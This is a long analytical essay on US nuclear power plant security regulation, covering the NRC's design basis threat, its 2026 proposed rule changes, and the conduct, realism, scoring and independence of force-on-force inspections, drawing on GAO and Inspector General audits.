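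This argument is sensible for missiles, but the industry has tried to apply it more widely. In 1994 it argued that the exclusion covered truck bombs, and the NRC replied that building a vehicle barrier was far more practical than stopping a missile. In 2003 the NEI used the same argument against the bigger bomb and some of the weapons. The commissioners asked their lawyers to submit a paper for approval on what makes an attack characteristic of an enemy. The lawyers wrote an analysis but did not submit it for approval.

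In 2006 Brian asked whether officers were supposed to demand passports from attackers coming through the fence. The NRC stated in 2007 that attackers' nationality and sponsors did not matter, only whether their capabilities fell within the design basis threat. This is the better test, since guards cannot know who sent the attackers.

In 2003 the NRC staff recommended leaving out attackers who enter a plant by air, because terrorists had rarely used that tactic against fixed sites. The bigger worry after September 11 was a hijacked airliner. Studies from that period, which Hall and Thomas summarize, found that nuclear plants were not designed to withstand the impact of a commercial jet. A crash could lead to a total meltdown, but only if several other things also failed.

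The NRC argued that stopping an aircraft takes military weapons, that a private company could not quickly confirm that a plane was hostile or get permission to fire, and that shooting at it could endanger people nearby. It left the job of preventing such attacks to the military and to airport and airline security. It ordered plant owners to prepare ways to keep the reactor and spent fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. From engineering studies of a limited number of plants, it concluded that a crash was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radiation to affect public health.

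About 820 of the 919 comments on the draft rule supported shields of steel beams and cables around the plants, or something similar. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, an advocacy group, had proposed these "beamhenges" in 2004. A shield works without missiles or permission to fire, so the limits on private guards are not a reason to reject one. The NRC's case against the shields therefore depends on its other argument, that the measures for limiting the damage are good enough. This seems plausible to me but is hard to check, because only some of the plants were studied and the details are secret.

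The court rejected Public Citizen's challenge in 2009, with Judge Thomas dissenting in part. Courts give agencies wide latitude in such cases, so the judges might not have made the same choice themselves. The NRC went somewhat further that year. It required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner and, according to the Congressional Research Service, required plants to have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats.

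### The proposal of June 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, including its security rules, to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks." The agency announced its proposal on June 23, 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) called it an "omnibus" covering many loosely related subjects, from drug tests to the storage of spent fuel. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC, 2026).

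The NRC's proposed rule (2026) would keep the attacker the same but change the goal of the defense. Guards must now prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of the spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would instead have to prevent a release of radiation above dose limits that the agency already uses in licensing reactors. For most plants, the limit is 25 rem to a person at the site boundary over two hours.

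Owners who choose the new goal would look for "achievable" target sets, which the attackers in the design basis threat could destroy, causing radiation to exceed the limit before anyone could prevent it. A plant that would have none even if guards and operators did nothing would be exempt from most of the physical security rule. A plant that had none only because guards or operators would act in time would have to protect its ability to take those actions. Any other plant would need a full security program.

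The proposal would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders and let each owner work out how many it needs. Owners could rely on local police for part or all of the armed response, but would need the commissioners' advance approval to rely on them entirely. Each guard would have to take part in a full exercise run by the owner once every three years instead of every year. Throughout the rules, "reasonable assurance" of security would replace "high assurance." The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same thing and that security rules should not aim for zero risk.

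The NRC's main reason for the new goal is that some new reactors have no conventional core, so "core damage" does not describe what could go wrong in them. The agency also says that fixed requirements, such as a minimum number of responders, keep owners from using better technology or building security into a plant's design. It estimates that the whole package, including the changes to drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate.

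As described earlier, Lyman objects that terrorists could melt down a reactor without this counting as sabotage. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman added that local police have other duties, might arrive late and might lack the training to fight modern terrorists. Twenty years earlier, Brian cited Department of Energy timelines suggesting that a SWAT team would need an hour and a half to two hours to join the fight, while attackers would win or lose within three to eight minutes. A new reactor that would take days to release any radiation could perhaps wait for the police, but most existing plants probably could not.

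The NRC expects that mostly new designs would use the alternatives, and it says existing plants would meet the new goal by continuing to prevent core damage. But existing plants could adopt the alternatives too, and the NRC would use inspections to check the results of any changes they made under the new criteria. The NRC also weakened its main reason for the new goal by asking the public whether it would benefit future reactors at all, since a separate set of security rules already offers them a flexible goal. If it would not, the change would mainly affect existing plants.

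Lyman did welcome one part of the proposal, which would strengthen protection against the theft of certain fuels, including a more highly enriched uranium that many small experimental reactors need. UCS also reported that the NRC had recently abolished its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which housed the staff who assessed the threat at the time of GAO's audit.

The public comment period closed on July 27, 2026. A final rule would take effect 30 days after publication, and owners would have 180 days from publication to comply. Until the NRC issues one, the existing requirements apply, including the ten armed responders and the duty to prevent core damage.

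## How is an inspection carried out, from planning to corrective action?

The design basis threat sets an upper limit on the mock attackers, and NRC inspectors must turn it into a specific attack on each plant. Through 2025, an inspection took two week-long visits. Inspectors spent the first week studying the site and planning. They returned two weeks later, and the attackers carried out the plan, normally in two exercises with different scenarios. Inspections used to include three exercises. In 2014, after cutting the number to two, the NRC also began inspecting one of the exercises that each owner must run every year.

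### Notice and target sets

The NRC tells the owner in advance when inspectors will arrive. It gave 8 to 12 weeks' notice, according to the *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009) by the Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. By 2016, the notices followed the schedule of the NRC's general inspection program for reactors, according to *Force on Force* (Way, 2016), a staff presentation. The NRC treats the dates as sensitive and does not release them to the public.

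A surprise inspection would be hard to arrange because the owner needs two complete guard forces at once, one to fight the mock attackers and one to protect the real plant, without unacceptable overtime. The owner also has to find and train referees. The drawback of advance notice is that the exercise shows how well guards defend a plant that has had two or three months to get ready.

Under OSRE, the owner drew up the target sets and the NRC reviewed them. In the later program, the NRC's own risk analysts drew them up several weeks before the first visit, after reviewing the plant's operating procedures and system documents with its engineers and security staff. To find the equipment that protects the reactor core, the agency uses risk models of how combinations of failures lead to a meltdown. For spent fuel, general knowledge of the plant is enough, according to a 2019 draft of the NRC's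 *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process*, its rules for rating lost exercises.

The analysts used to review target sets during planning week. That left them little time, and disagreements about what belonged in a target set could still be unresolved when the exercises began. By 2025 the NRC reviewed target sets under a separate inspection procedure.

Many of these arguments are likely to be about operators. If an operator could restore cooling by opening a valve by hand, attackers would have to prevent that as well as destroy the pumps, so counting the operator's action makes the target set larger and the attack harder. Owners therefore gain from every action the NRC lets them count. In 2009 the agency tightened the conditions, requiring owners to show that operators had the training, equipment and physical ability to do the job while the plant was under attack. An action did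 not count if high radiation would stop the operators, or if they would have to confront attackers or cross ground that attackers held.

### Planning week

The first visit began with briefings in which the owner's staff explained how they protected the plant. The inspectors then walked the site, looking for targets, routes to those targets and places where an exercise would be difficult to control, according to *NRC Overview of Security Training Programs at Nuclear Power Reactor Sites*, a conference paper by Leach, an NRC staff member.

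As of 2009, inspectors also checked that the perimeter alarm sensors worked as designed. They looked for ways a real attacker might get past the sensors, which the NRC calls challenge testing, and watched some of the guards demonstrate their tactics.

NRC specialists next ran tabletop drills, using a model of the site to take the plant's security staff through a series of hypothetical attacks. They asked how many defenders would respond, where they would stand and what they would do, and discussed what local, state and federal police would contribute. Because a tabletop drill needs no guards in the field and no referees, a team can try many attacks in a few days and save the live exercises for the ones most likely to succeed.

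The inspectors then wrote the scenarios. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command worked with them, and the NRC gives these advisers four jobs:

- help the inspectors develop the scenarios
- give the mock attackers technical advice
- help evaluate the plant's guards and security systems
- evaluate independently how well the attackers performed

The last job matters because a plant can win against a clumsy attack, and inspectors need to know when that has happened. But the advisers are not fully independent judges of the attack, since they helped plan it and coached the team.

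Under NRC guidance, team leaders were to choose scenarios that challenged the plant's defenses and targeted the site's specific weaknesses. At the Department of Energy's own nuclear facilities, assessors instead choose from a catalog of attacks that a team at each site develops and a federal security official approves. The NRC wrote its attacks with little involvement from the plant's owner, and its staff counted this as one of the program's three main protections against conflicts of interest. The other two were a mock adversary force that is separate from the plant's guards, though the industry employs it, and standard laser equipment that the NRC supplies.

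Most of the regional NRC staff whom auditors interviewed in 2009 described the inspections by headquarters teams as excessively adversarial, and a few thought the scenarios exaggerated the real threat. Headquarters staff who gave an opinion thought the exercises were fair. All the force-on-force inspectors at headquarters had a military or police background, but most had been doing these inspections for less than two years. The regional inspectors tended to have more experience with plant inspections and the NRC's rules. The auditors concluded that the disagreements had not compromised the inspections. The regional staff's complaint may not count against the program, because an exercise that tries to find a way through the defenses has to be adversarial.

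### Two weeks to prepare the attack

At the end of planning week, the inspectors gave their scenarios to the mock adversary force, which worked out a detailed mission for each. The inspectors approved the missions and passed them to the owner. While the mock adversary force rehearsed, the owner's staff prepared tables listing the exercise events and the controllers, or referees, who would cover them. The staff also worked out how to simulate anything that could not happen for real.

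The owner could also use these two weeks to object to a scenario as unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat. A formal process for such disputes has existed since 2009. NRC managers handle them at the lowest level that can settle them and pass them upward if necessary, so that the team leader can continue the inspection. Starting in 2027, the NRC will extend the two weeks to three, in response to what it calls external stakeholder feedback.

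For those two weeks, some of the owner's staff knew the full plan of an attack that their colleagues were preparing to meet. They needed it to run the exercise safely, but the guards would stay unaware of the scenario only if these people kept quiet. Before 2016, the NRC also asked each plant to name a dedicated "insider" to support the inspection by providing the inside information that the design basis threat allows attackers to have. According to Way, it later stopped doing so.

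### The exercise

Guards and attackers both use laser gear called the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System, or MILES. The NRC gets it through the Department of Energy, which developed the standard for testing and calibrating it. At the commissioners' request, NRC staff considered using the plants' own laser gear instead, but found that it varied too much in safety and capability. The NEI also preferred the NRC's equipment. Common equipment matters for the result as well as for safety, because a team whose lasers miss or whose sensors fail can lose for reasons unrelated to its skill.

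Controllers follow the mock attack, apply the effects of simulated weapons and keep the participants safe. They are needed partly because lasers can show who shot whom but not whether an explosive charge would have opened a steel door. The 2009 audit found that controllers were typically plant employees, so they were refereeing a contest that their own company wanted to win, although inspectors watched them.

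Judging by the NRC's records, poor refereeing seems to have been a bigger problem than biased refereeing. In 2016, Way's working group found that the NRC had no guidance on how to train controllers, which contributed to confusion in the plants' own drills. When the COVID-19 pandemic forced the NRC to shorten exercise days, plants moved some participant briefings onto computers. Leach reports that inspectors used the time saved to watch the attackers and controllers prepare, and became more confident that both knew the plan.

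Controllers or inspectors may have to pause an exercise because of a safety or administrative problem. The NRC calls this a hold. The agency may also cancel an exercise, as it did with three planned for 2025, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in federal funding. The NRC backgrounder *Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes the goal as balancing people's safety and the plant's actual security with as much realism as possible.

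After the exercise, the plant owner's staff critique their own performance. The inspectors judge this critique as well as the exercise, checking that the staff have spotted what went wrong and entered it in the system the plant uses to track problems until they are fixed. This check is useful because the staff will have to find most of their weaknesses without the NRC's help before the next inspection three years later.

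### Who won?

Through 2025 the NRC rated each exercise effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate. To illustrate these ratings, suppose the target set is three pumps, any one of which can keep the reactor cool.

If the guards stop the attackers before they damage any pump, the exercise is effective. If the attackers simulate blowing up one pump and are then all shot, it is marginal, because the guards saved the target set as a whole but lost part of it. If the attackers destroy two pumps, the exercise is still marginal, even though only one pump is left to prevent a meltdown. The rating is therefore a poor guide to how close the attackers came to succeeding.

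If the attackers destroy the third pump, the exercise is ineffective, even if the guards kill them all a minute later. This is because the attackers in the design basis threat are willing to die. They have to simulate destroying each pump, not just reach it.

The NRC's *Analysis of Indeterminate Exercise Outcomes* reports that the agency rated 34 exercises from 2006 through 2018 as indeterminate, meaning that an anomaly had made the result impossible to judge. Most involved failures of control, malfunctions in the simulation equipment or too many holds. All four indeterminate exercises in 2012 and 2013 resulted from mistakes by poorly trained controllers.

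An exercise can also be indeterminate when the guards win by using a defense that is not in the plant's written strategy. In 2014, for example, a guard position that the owner had left out of the strategy helped defeat the attackers, although the guards had planned and practiced using it. The NRC tests the strategy it has on file, and a defense missing from that strategy may also be missing on another shift. In the pump example, the exercise might be indeterminate if a guard in an unlisted position shot the last attacker on the way to the third pump.

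The NRC dropped the marginal category for inspections from January 2026 onward. Its definition of an ineffective exercise still requires the loss of the whole target set, so an exercise in which only one or two of the three pumps are lost would presumably now count as effective. Inspectors could still write up the mistakes that let the attackers get that far. The commissioners have since approved a further change in how the NRC characterizes outcomes.

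### After a loss

When guards lose an exercise, the owner must consider whether the plant can wait for a permanent repair. If it cannot, the owner takes a compensatory measure, such as posting an extra guard to cover a gap, until the repair is complete. Way reported that some owners were taking immediate measures that NRC rules did not require. The NRC's *Clarification of Compensatory Measure Requirements for Physical Protection Program Deficiencies* (2017) addresses this issue.

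The inspectors then record a finding, unless the problem is minor. This differs from OSRE, under which losing an exercise broke no rule. The NRC rates findings at power plants Green (very low significance), White (low to moderate), Yellow (substantial) or Red (high). Green findings need no further action from the agency once the plant has corrected the problem, but the other colors bring more oversight, which can go as far as an order to shut down. At the two fuel facilities, the NRC instead assigns violations one of four severity levels.

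Until the end of 2025, the NRC determined the color for exercises using a points system, explained in its *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2022). An ineffective exercise received the most points, followed by a marginal one and then an indeterminate one, while an effective exercise received none. Inspectors added the points for both exercises, then lowered the total slightly if the plant's security record was otherwise good or raised it slightly if the plant had other serious security problems outstanding.

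A first inspection could lead to a finding no worse than Yellow, and only a plant that already had such problems could get that. If one exercise was rated ineffective and the other was rated anything other than effective, the NRC returned to run two more. These carried slightly more points, and a good record elsewhere no longer helped the plant. If the guards lost both, the finding could be Red.

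To reach Red, then, a plant had to lose at least three exercises out of four and win none. Suppose its guards would lose half of all such fights, and so fail to prevent a meltdown half the time. If, for simplicity, every exercise ends in a clear win or loss and the repairs change nothing, the guards would lose both exercises in the first inspection a quarter of the time, and both repeat exercises in a quarter of those cases. They would therefore reach Red in about one inspection in sixteen.

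According to the NRC, all eight ineffective exercises from 2018 through 2025 led to Green findings, the lowest level on a scale that rises to Red.

Under the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, an ineffective exercise now always results in a Green finding, although managers may look further into a case that the rules do not seem to capture. In exchange, the follow-up is stricter, and the NRC must review the owner's corrections and run another exercise. The 2019 draft would have let inspectors choose a lighter response when the loss raised doubts about only part of the plant's strategy or the actions of individual guards. The final version does not make that distinction, so a plant that loses because one guard was in the wrong place must still go through another exercise.

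### Why the NRC settled for a mild penalty

The NRC mainly argues that one lost exercise may not show how effective a plant's security is overall, because mock attacks have artificial features and safety limits. For the same reason, the agency allowed a higher maximum rating for two losses than for one. Two losses to different attacks on different routes suggest a problem with the whole strategy, while a single loss may only reveal a weak point on one route. The switch to one exercise per inspection in 2026 provides less evidence, which is consistent with a lower rating.

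This argument has some merit. Guards who would lose only one exercise in twenty still have about a 10 percent chance of losing at least one of the two exercises in an inspection. With some 18 inspections a year, a heavy penalty for every loss would regularly fall on well-defended plants.

The NRC also sees the exercises mainly as a way to find weaknesses and get them fixed. If the owner protects the weak point immediately, corrects it and then shows in another exercise that the correction works, a fine would add little to safety. It might also do harm by giving owners more reason to dispute scenarios and controllers more reason to favor their own side. The OSRE program suggests that owners will spend money to avoid losing even when there is no penalty.

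But the color is supposed to show how much a weakness matters, and a weakness that lets attackers destroy everything on their list matters a great deal if it is real. The NRC is unsure whether it is real, but a Green finding implies that it is minor. The agency could instead have given the finding a serious but provisional rating until the repeat exercise.

The NRC still publishes only whether a security finding is Green or worse, so the public could not tell a Green finding for losing to the mock attackers from one for a minor cybersecurity lapse. In 2025, inspectors made 61 security findings at power plants, of which 57 were Green and 41 concerned cybersecurity.

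## How realistic are the mock attacks?

The NRC's case for mild penalties depends on the artificial features of a mock attack, so it matters which side those features help. If they help the guards, a win for the guards is weak evidence of good security, and a loss is strong evidence of bad security. If they help the attackers, the reverse is true.

Suppose, as an invented example, that strong plants would stop 95 percent of real attacks and weak plants would stop half. In a perfectly realistic exercise, weak plants would lose ten times as often as strong ones, so one loss would be a serious warning. If the exercise were easier for the defenders, so that weak plants lost 10 percent of the time and strong plants 1 percent, a loss would be just as serious a warning, but a win would be almost no evidence of strength because nearly every plant would win. If the exercise instead favored the attackers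 so much that weak plants lost 90 percent of the time and strong plants 40 percent, a loss would mean much less, but a win would be good evidence of strength because strong plants would win six times as often as weak ones.

Most of the artificial features that auditors have documented helped the guards, but the changes NRC staff announced in 2026 are mainly meant to remove features that help the attackers.

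### Extra guards and rubber guns

GAO's 2003 audit described weaknesses in the exercises under OSRE, the NRC's first program. Plant owners had up to 12 months' notice, and many used it to add guards, fences and defensive positions. The inspection reports mentioned extra guards on only 11 of the 80 visits, far fewer than an NRC official had counted.

In November 2000 the NRC stopped owners from adding guards, barriers or positions for an exercise. It made only eight more visits before September 11, and the ban did not cover extra training. The Department of Energy also gave its nuclear sites up to a year's notice and let them strengthen their defenses, but it required them to write the improvements into their security plans, and inspectors came back to check that they had kept them. This seems better than a ban because it makes the preparation for a test permanent.

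OSRE's mock attackers were also poorly trained for the role. Most were guards who had trained to defend a plant but not to attack one, and the managers who filled in had little or no training even in defense. The Department of Energy's attackers trained in offensive tactics and, according to its officials, learned to think like terrorists. A plant that beat OSRE's attackers had not shown that it could beat attackers with that kind of training.

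Attackers and guards generally carried rubber guns, and plant employees acting as referees decided whether a shot had hit. In one exercise, the referees reported that they could not tell when someone had fired or whether anyone had been hit. Such errors could favor either side, but the referees worked for the plant's owner, so they may have tended to favor the guards when a shot was in doubt. A few visits used laser gear, which reproduced the stress of a real fight, according to one inspection report.

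The NRC at first held back some of the mock attackers' abilities. It planned to use all of them in a second round of visits that began in 2000, but the program stopped before any exercise did. The Department of Energy used its full list of attacker abilities and often went beyond it.

Guards probably also hesitate less in exercises than they would in a real attack, because firing a laser at a colleague carries no risk of prosecution. At the time of the audit, state law largely determined when a private guard could shoot. In New Hampshire, guards could not use deadly force if they could safely retreat, while Texas let them stand their ground to defend property. NRC officials feared that guards who were unsure of their rights would hesitate, and 7 of the 80 reports found that guards misunderstood or misapplied the agency's guidance on deadly force.

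Even when an exercise revealed a weakness, the NRC was slow to report it. It aimed to issue a report within 45 days, but it missed this goal in 46 of 76 cases and took 98 days on average. Owners then had an average of 51 days to make a permanent repair, although those with severe problems had to put temporary protection in place in the meantime.

### The NRC's objection

The NRC rejected the audit as unbalanced. It complained that GAO had described the program as it was before September 11, and it called the problems "relatively minor" and the examples anecdotal. The NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, repeated the complaint in October 2003 in letters to the head of GAO and the two congressmen who had requested the audit (NRC, 2003). He wrote that GAO had drawn broad conclusions from isolated problems that the NRC itself had found, and that the NRC had postponed the exercises partly for the safety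 of the participants during a period of heightened threat. He also cited the industry's estimate that it had hired about 2,000 more guards since September 11, and reported that the NRC had completed 11 pilot exercises, some with new equipment.

Diaz had a point, since the plants were probably much better defended than in 2001. But GAO had examined whether the NRC's inspections could show how secure the plants were, and had not assessed the plants' security itself. The NRC did not comment on GAO's conclusions or recommendations, and the program it launched in November 2004 adopted several of the recommendations, including laser gear, trained attackers and more frequent visits.

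### What GAO saw in the new program

Between November 2004 and January 2006, GAO staff watched three inspections at two plants. The exercises were more realistic than OSRE's. The attacking force was as large as the design basis threat allows and had explosives, a vehicle bomb and an insider who gave it information. NRC officials said the attackers had trained in military tactics.

Some of the remaining problems, such as leaks, helped the guards. During one of the safety walks that staff make before each exercise, a plant employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which equipment the attackers would try to reach that evening. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position inside the fence before the exercise started, which may have revealed their route. GAO also noted that many people attended each exercise and had access to the scenario. All of them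 had signed a nondisclosure form, but any of them could have revealed something by accident.

It is impossible to know whether the leaks changed who won. But a guard who knows the target has a large advantage, because much of the difficulty of defending a plant is that attackers could choose any of several targets. The NRC told GAO that it had revised its safety-walk procedures and instructed inspectors to watch for signs that guards knew the plan.

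The guards could also guess when the attack would come. The NRC used the same schedule of daytime and nighttime attacks at each inspection GAO observed, and the attackers typically started soon after the agreed window opened. NRC officials said that attackers sometimes waited longer. Starting promptly spares everyone a long wait, but it means the exercise hardly tests whether guards notice an attack when they are bored and expecting nothing.

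At one plant, the attackers got inside the fence in all three exercises and reached their targets in two. It was unclear whether the guards had shot them before they got there, because the laser gear had malfunctioned and some of the referees were volunteers from the plant's staff with no background in security.

In two of those exercises, guards left bullet-resistant positions outside and moved inside once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat contains, leaving nobody covering the hole that the attackers had made in the fence. Guards in a real attack would not know how many attackers to expect. Holding the mock attackers to the design basis threat therefore limits the test and can also teach guards to assume that the fight is over when more attackers could still be on their way.

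The NRC could not confirm that the plant's strategy worked. It required the owner to install more equipment immediately, and inspectors stayed until it was in place. The owner told GAO that it spent another $37 million over the next six months. It raised guard positions that had been at ground level, demolished several buildings that attackers could have hidden behind, and put more guards and cameras inside. When the NRC returned, it concluded that the guards had defended the plant adequately. In this case, even though the exercise had faulty equipment and untrained referees, it exposed weaknesses that were worth a lot of money to fix.

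The lasers were more useful on the second visit, when they showed that several guards were shooting at attackers who were out of range. A referee watching a drill with rubber guns could hardly have noticed this.

GAO also found that inspections often left the inner defenses untested, because an exercise ends when the guards stop the attack, and this happened early in a number of the exercises GAO watched. A plant with good outer defenses can therefore succeed without showing whether the guards inside know what to do. NEI proposed letting the attackers continue through each layer of defense, and NRC officials thought the idea worth considering.

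Twenty years later, King, the NRC's senior staff manager, used the same weakness to argue for two exercises per inspection. King wrote that a single exercise might end quickly, test only one narrow route and give too much weight to its artificial features. In April 2026 the commissioners nevertheless told the staff to keep to one.

GAO recommended that the NRC keep reducing the artificial features of the exercises. GAO's auditors had seen only two plants, and the NRC had inspected only 20 of 65 sites by November 2005, so the problems may have been either more or less common elsewhere.

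### What the Inspector General examined

The NRC Office of the Inspector General audited the program in the first half of 2009. Its auditors watched two inspections and interviewed staff from headquarters and all four regional offices, as well as plant employees and industry representatives. They examined whether the program was thorough, consistent and in line with NRC standards, and concluded that it had adequate management controls.

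The audit is a useful check on how the NRC ran the program but only indirect evidence of realism, because an inspection can follow every procedure and still begin at a predictable hour. The report has no findings on scenario secrecy or start times, which GAO had criticized three years earlier.

Until shortly before the audit, the headquarters inspectors who wrote the mock attacks did not have to meet the training standard that applied to the NRC's other security inspectors. By April 2009, nine of the twelve had basic certification and one was fully certified. The NRC had also created a form for recording the lessons of each inspection, which staff had previously passed on by word of mouth. The auditors thought these changes could make the program more rigorous but considered it too early to judge them.

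Headquarters and some regional inspectors also disagreed about how hard to probe a plant's alarms, which affected whether owners thought the tests were fair.

The Inspector General recommended a plan for regular communication between headquarters managers and regional staff, and more cross-training and temporary exchanges between them. Both recommendations address the disagreements inside the agency, and neither would have changed how realistic the mock attacks were.

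### What helps the attackers

King's 2026 paper argues that simulations and time-outs can skew the results of an exercise. The NRC uses this as a reason not to treat a loss by the defenders as a violation. That reasoning holds only if simulations and time-outs usually help the attackers, and King gives no figures on whether they do.

Simulated breaches probably help the mock attackers in some cases. A real explosive charge might fail, and its noise would show the guards where the attackers were. If the simulation leaves out either the risk of failure or the noise, the attackers get through more easily than they should. If a referee makes them wait too long to complete a simulated breach, they get through less easily than they should.

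Time-outs are harder to classify because they can help either side. If a referee stops the exercise just after the attackers have surprised the guards, the guards get time to think, but a stop while the attackers are pinned down helps the attackers.

The attackers also benefit from what NRC inspectors learn about the plant while planning the attack. A real team would need a very well-placed insider to learn as much. This assumption is demanding, but it is consistent with the design basis threat, which allows for inside help, and it is useful for finding weaknesses. Because of it, the mock attackers' success rate does not directly estimate how often real attackers would succeed.

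The staff's main example is the unattended opening, the NRC's term for a narrow path through a security boundary, such as a large drainpipe. If the mock attackers cannot safely crawl through it, the organizers have to pretend that they did, and the guards may never get the chance to detect or shoot at them on the way. King writes that such simulations are often unrealistic and unfair to the guards. The industry adds that these tactics are expensive to simulate and have led to exercises that nobody could score.

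### The two changes of 2026

King told the commissioners in February 2026 that the staff would stop including certain tactics, such as using unattended openings, in the exercises. Inspectors would look for such weaknesses during other security inspections instead. The staff also planned to adopt a scoring matrix that limits how many of the attackers' abilities one scenario can combine.

A working group of the NRC, the Department of Defense and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons program recommended that the NRC adapt the Department of Energy's Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix to its own design basis threat. The industry would write the NRC's version, and NRC staff would evaluate it before endorsing it.

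The actual scores are not public, but an invented example shows how a cap could work. Suppose the limit is 8 points, and a vehicle bomb counts for 4, an insider who joins the fight for 3, heavy explosives for 2 and an attack from two directions for 2. Inspectors could use the bomb, the explosives and the attack from two directions, for a total of 8. Adding the insider would bring the total to 11, so they would have to drop either the bomb or both the explosives and the second direction of attack.

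King informed the commissioners of both changes but did not ask for a vote. The commissioners' decision that April approved other parts of the paper and did not mention either change. It described the program's aim as learning and correcting weaknesses, which does not settle how hard the attacks should be.

NEI had planned to submit its proposed matrix in February. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) listed a four-hour meeting with NEI about it on March 24, closed to the public. The NRC's *Pre-submittal Meeting for NEI Scoring Methodology* (2026) announced a second closed meeting on April 22, when the submission was still only planned. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, said changes to the scoring would begin within a few months, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC (2026) issued a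 new force-on-force inspection procedure on June 5.

### The case that the tests become fairer

The best reason to use a matrix is that it would make inspections more consistent. Each inspection team writes its own attack, so without a common measure one plant may face a much harder attack than another. The industry had complained about inconsistent inspections before 2009, and many of the inspectors who wrote the attacks were new to the job at the time. A shared score would help an inexperienced team judge whether a scenario was unusually hard, and would make results easier to compare.

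A matrix could also reduce disputes between owners and the NRC over scenarios, because the two sides could argue once about its points instead of arguing about the attack at every plant. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) has written guidance on scenarios, and in May 2025 it asked the NRC to review a revised version without charge. The NRC's *Response to the Nuclear Energy Institute's Request for a Fee Exemption* concerns that request.

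King also expects simpler scenarios to be more realistic. Each extra attacker ability has to be simulated, which creates another chance for a referee's ruling to decide the result. The staff want to use intelligence to focus on the abilities that attackers are most likely to have. This is sensible up to a point, since an attack that uses every ability in the design basis threat at once is less likely than one that uses a few of them well.

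The same reasoning applies to unattended openings. If the organizers simply declare that attackers have come through a pipe, losing to them shows little about the guards, so removing such an attack would make a loss more informative.

Groom argues that the owners' greater role in planning exercises, including how the attackers break in, will also make the exercises more realistic, because owners "know their facilities better than we do." Owners probably know best how long a particular door would hold. But they also know which attacks their guards would find hardest to stop, and they have a reason not to suggest those attacks.

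### The case that the tests become easier

King describes a maximum score but no minimum. If the matrix were meant only to make attacks consistent, it would also need to stop teams from choosing ones that are too easy. As described, it can only make attacks easier. If the maximum ever forces a team to choose an easier attack, plants will win more often without having improved.

King says the cap keeps scenarios reasonable for a private security force to defend against. The NRC had already applied that test to the design basis threat, so inspectors using the matrix would shorten the list of attackers' abilities a second time for the same reason.

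For some combinations, it is fair to read the list as what attackers might be able to do, not what they would all do in one attack. But the public rule explicitly allows for a vehicle bomb "coordinated with an external assault", and for several groups attacking through several entry points with inside help. The law requires exercises to simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable." A points cap that ruled out any of these combinations would be hard to square with that requirement, because a combination can exceed the cap and still be practicable to simulate.

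King acknowledges that the changes could create a "perception" that the exercises do not test the full threat. That perception would be correct for any combination above the cap. OSRE's exercises also left out some abilities, but a matrix at least makes the limit explicit, so Congress or an auditor could examine it. The public cannot examine it as long as the NRC and NEI develop the matrix in closed meetings.

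The Department of Energy is a less reassuring precedent than it appears. When GAO compared the two agencies, the department's list of weapons for sabotage attacks was longer than the NRC's, so a similar cap would leave the NRC's attackers weaker unless it was adjusted for the difference. The NRC's background paper on the industry's proposal shows that NEI first asked the agency to stop running the exercises, and offered a grading method as part of its second choice. Lyman, a persistent critic of the program, objected to the industry's 1999 plan for owner-run exercises because it gave too many opportunities to "tilt the playing field" toward the guards, and the same concern applies to a scoring system that the guards' employers write.

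Owners who know the points could also work out which combinations can never appear in an exercise, and spend less on defending against them. The guards who left their posts after counting the attackers had learned one limit of the test, and their employers would learn several more from the matrix.

Dropping the openings from the exercises has a similar drawback. Real attackers might choose a narrow pipe because it is awkward and the guards do not practice defending it. An ordinary inspection can confirm that the pipe has a grate and an alarm, but cannot show how long a determined person would need to get past them. The NRC could measure that time separately by having someone try to get through the opening, or a copy of it, outside the mock attack. Using the measured time in the exercise would remove much of the unfairness while still letting the mock attackers use the opening.

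The NRC could also use the matrix to measure how difficult an attack is without limiting its difficulty. If inspectors could exceed the threshold and recorded each attack's score beside its result, the NRC could treat a narrow loss to a very hard attack more leniently than a loss to an easy one. It would also learn which plants had won only against easy attacks.

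## Who plays the attacker, and can that team be independent?

A hard scenario tests little if the mock attackers do not try to win. Since 2004 the nuclear industry has hired and paid them, while the NRC has told them what to attack. The first company to manage them, Wackenhut, also guarded about half of the plants they were going to attack. The NRC has reported no case of the attackers holding back to benefit an employer. But the agency could not enforce the promises meant to prevent this, and in 2019 it had no plan for replacing the attackers if the industry stopped supplying them.

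### Why the industry got the job

In pilot exercises in 2003, the attackers, mostly plant guards, did not always attack as well as a trained force would, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). The commissioners wanted a better team by October 2004, when plants had to be ready for the stronger design basis threat. In December 2003 the staff gave them five choices:

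- let each owner go on finding attackers for each exercise
- have each owner train its own team to NRC standards
- have the industry train one pool of attackers to NRC standards
- use NRC employees or contractors
- use other federal personnel

The NRC staff recommended the pool of plant guards. An NRC team would have needed 40 new employees with special operations or security training, and the staff did not think it could hire and equip them in time. The benefit the staff valued most was that guards would return to their plants after two or three years as attackers and teach their colleagues what they had learned.

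Industry representatives had preferred to leave the teams under each company's control, and worried that a permanent team would become so good that it exceeded the design basis threat. This concern was reasonable because the NRC can limit the number of attackers and their weapons more easily than their skill, and people who attack one plant after another get more practice than a terrorist cell could. But an inspection meant to find weaknesses benefits from skilled attackers.

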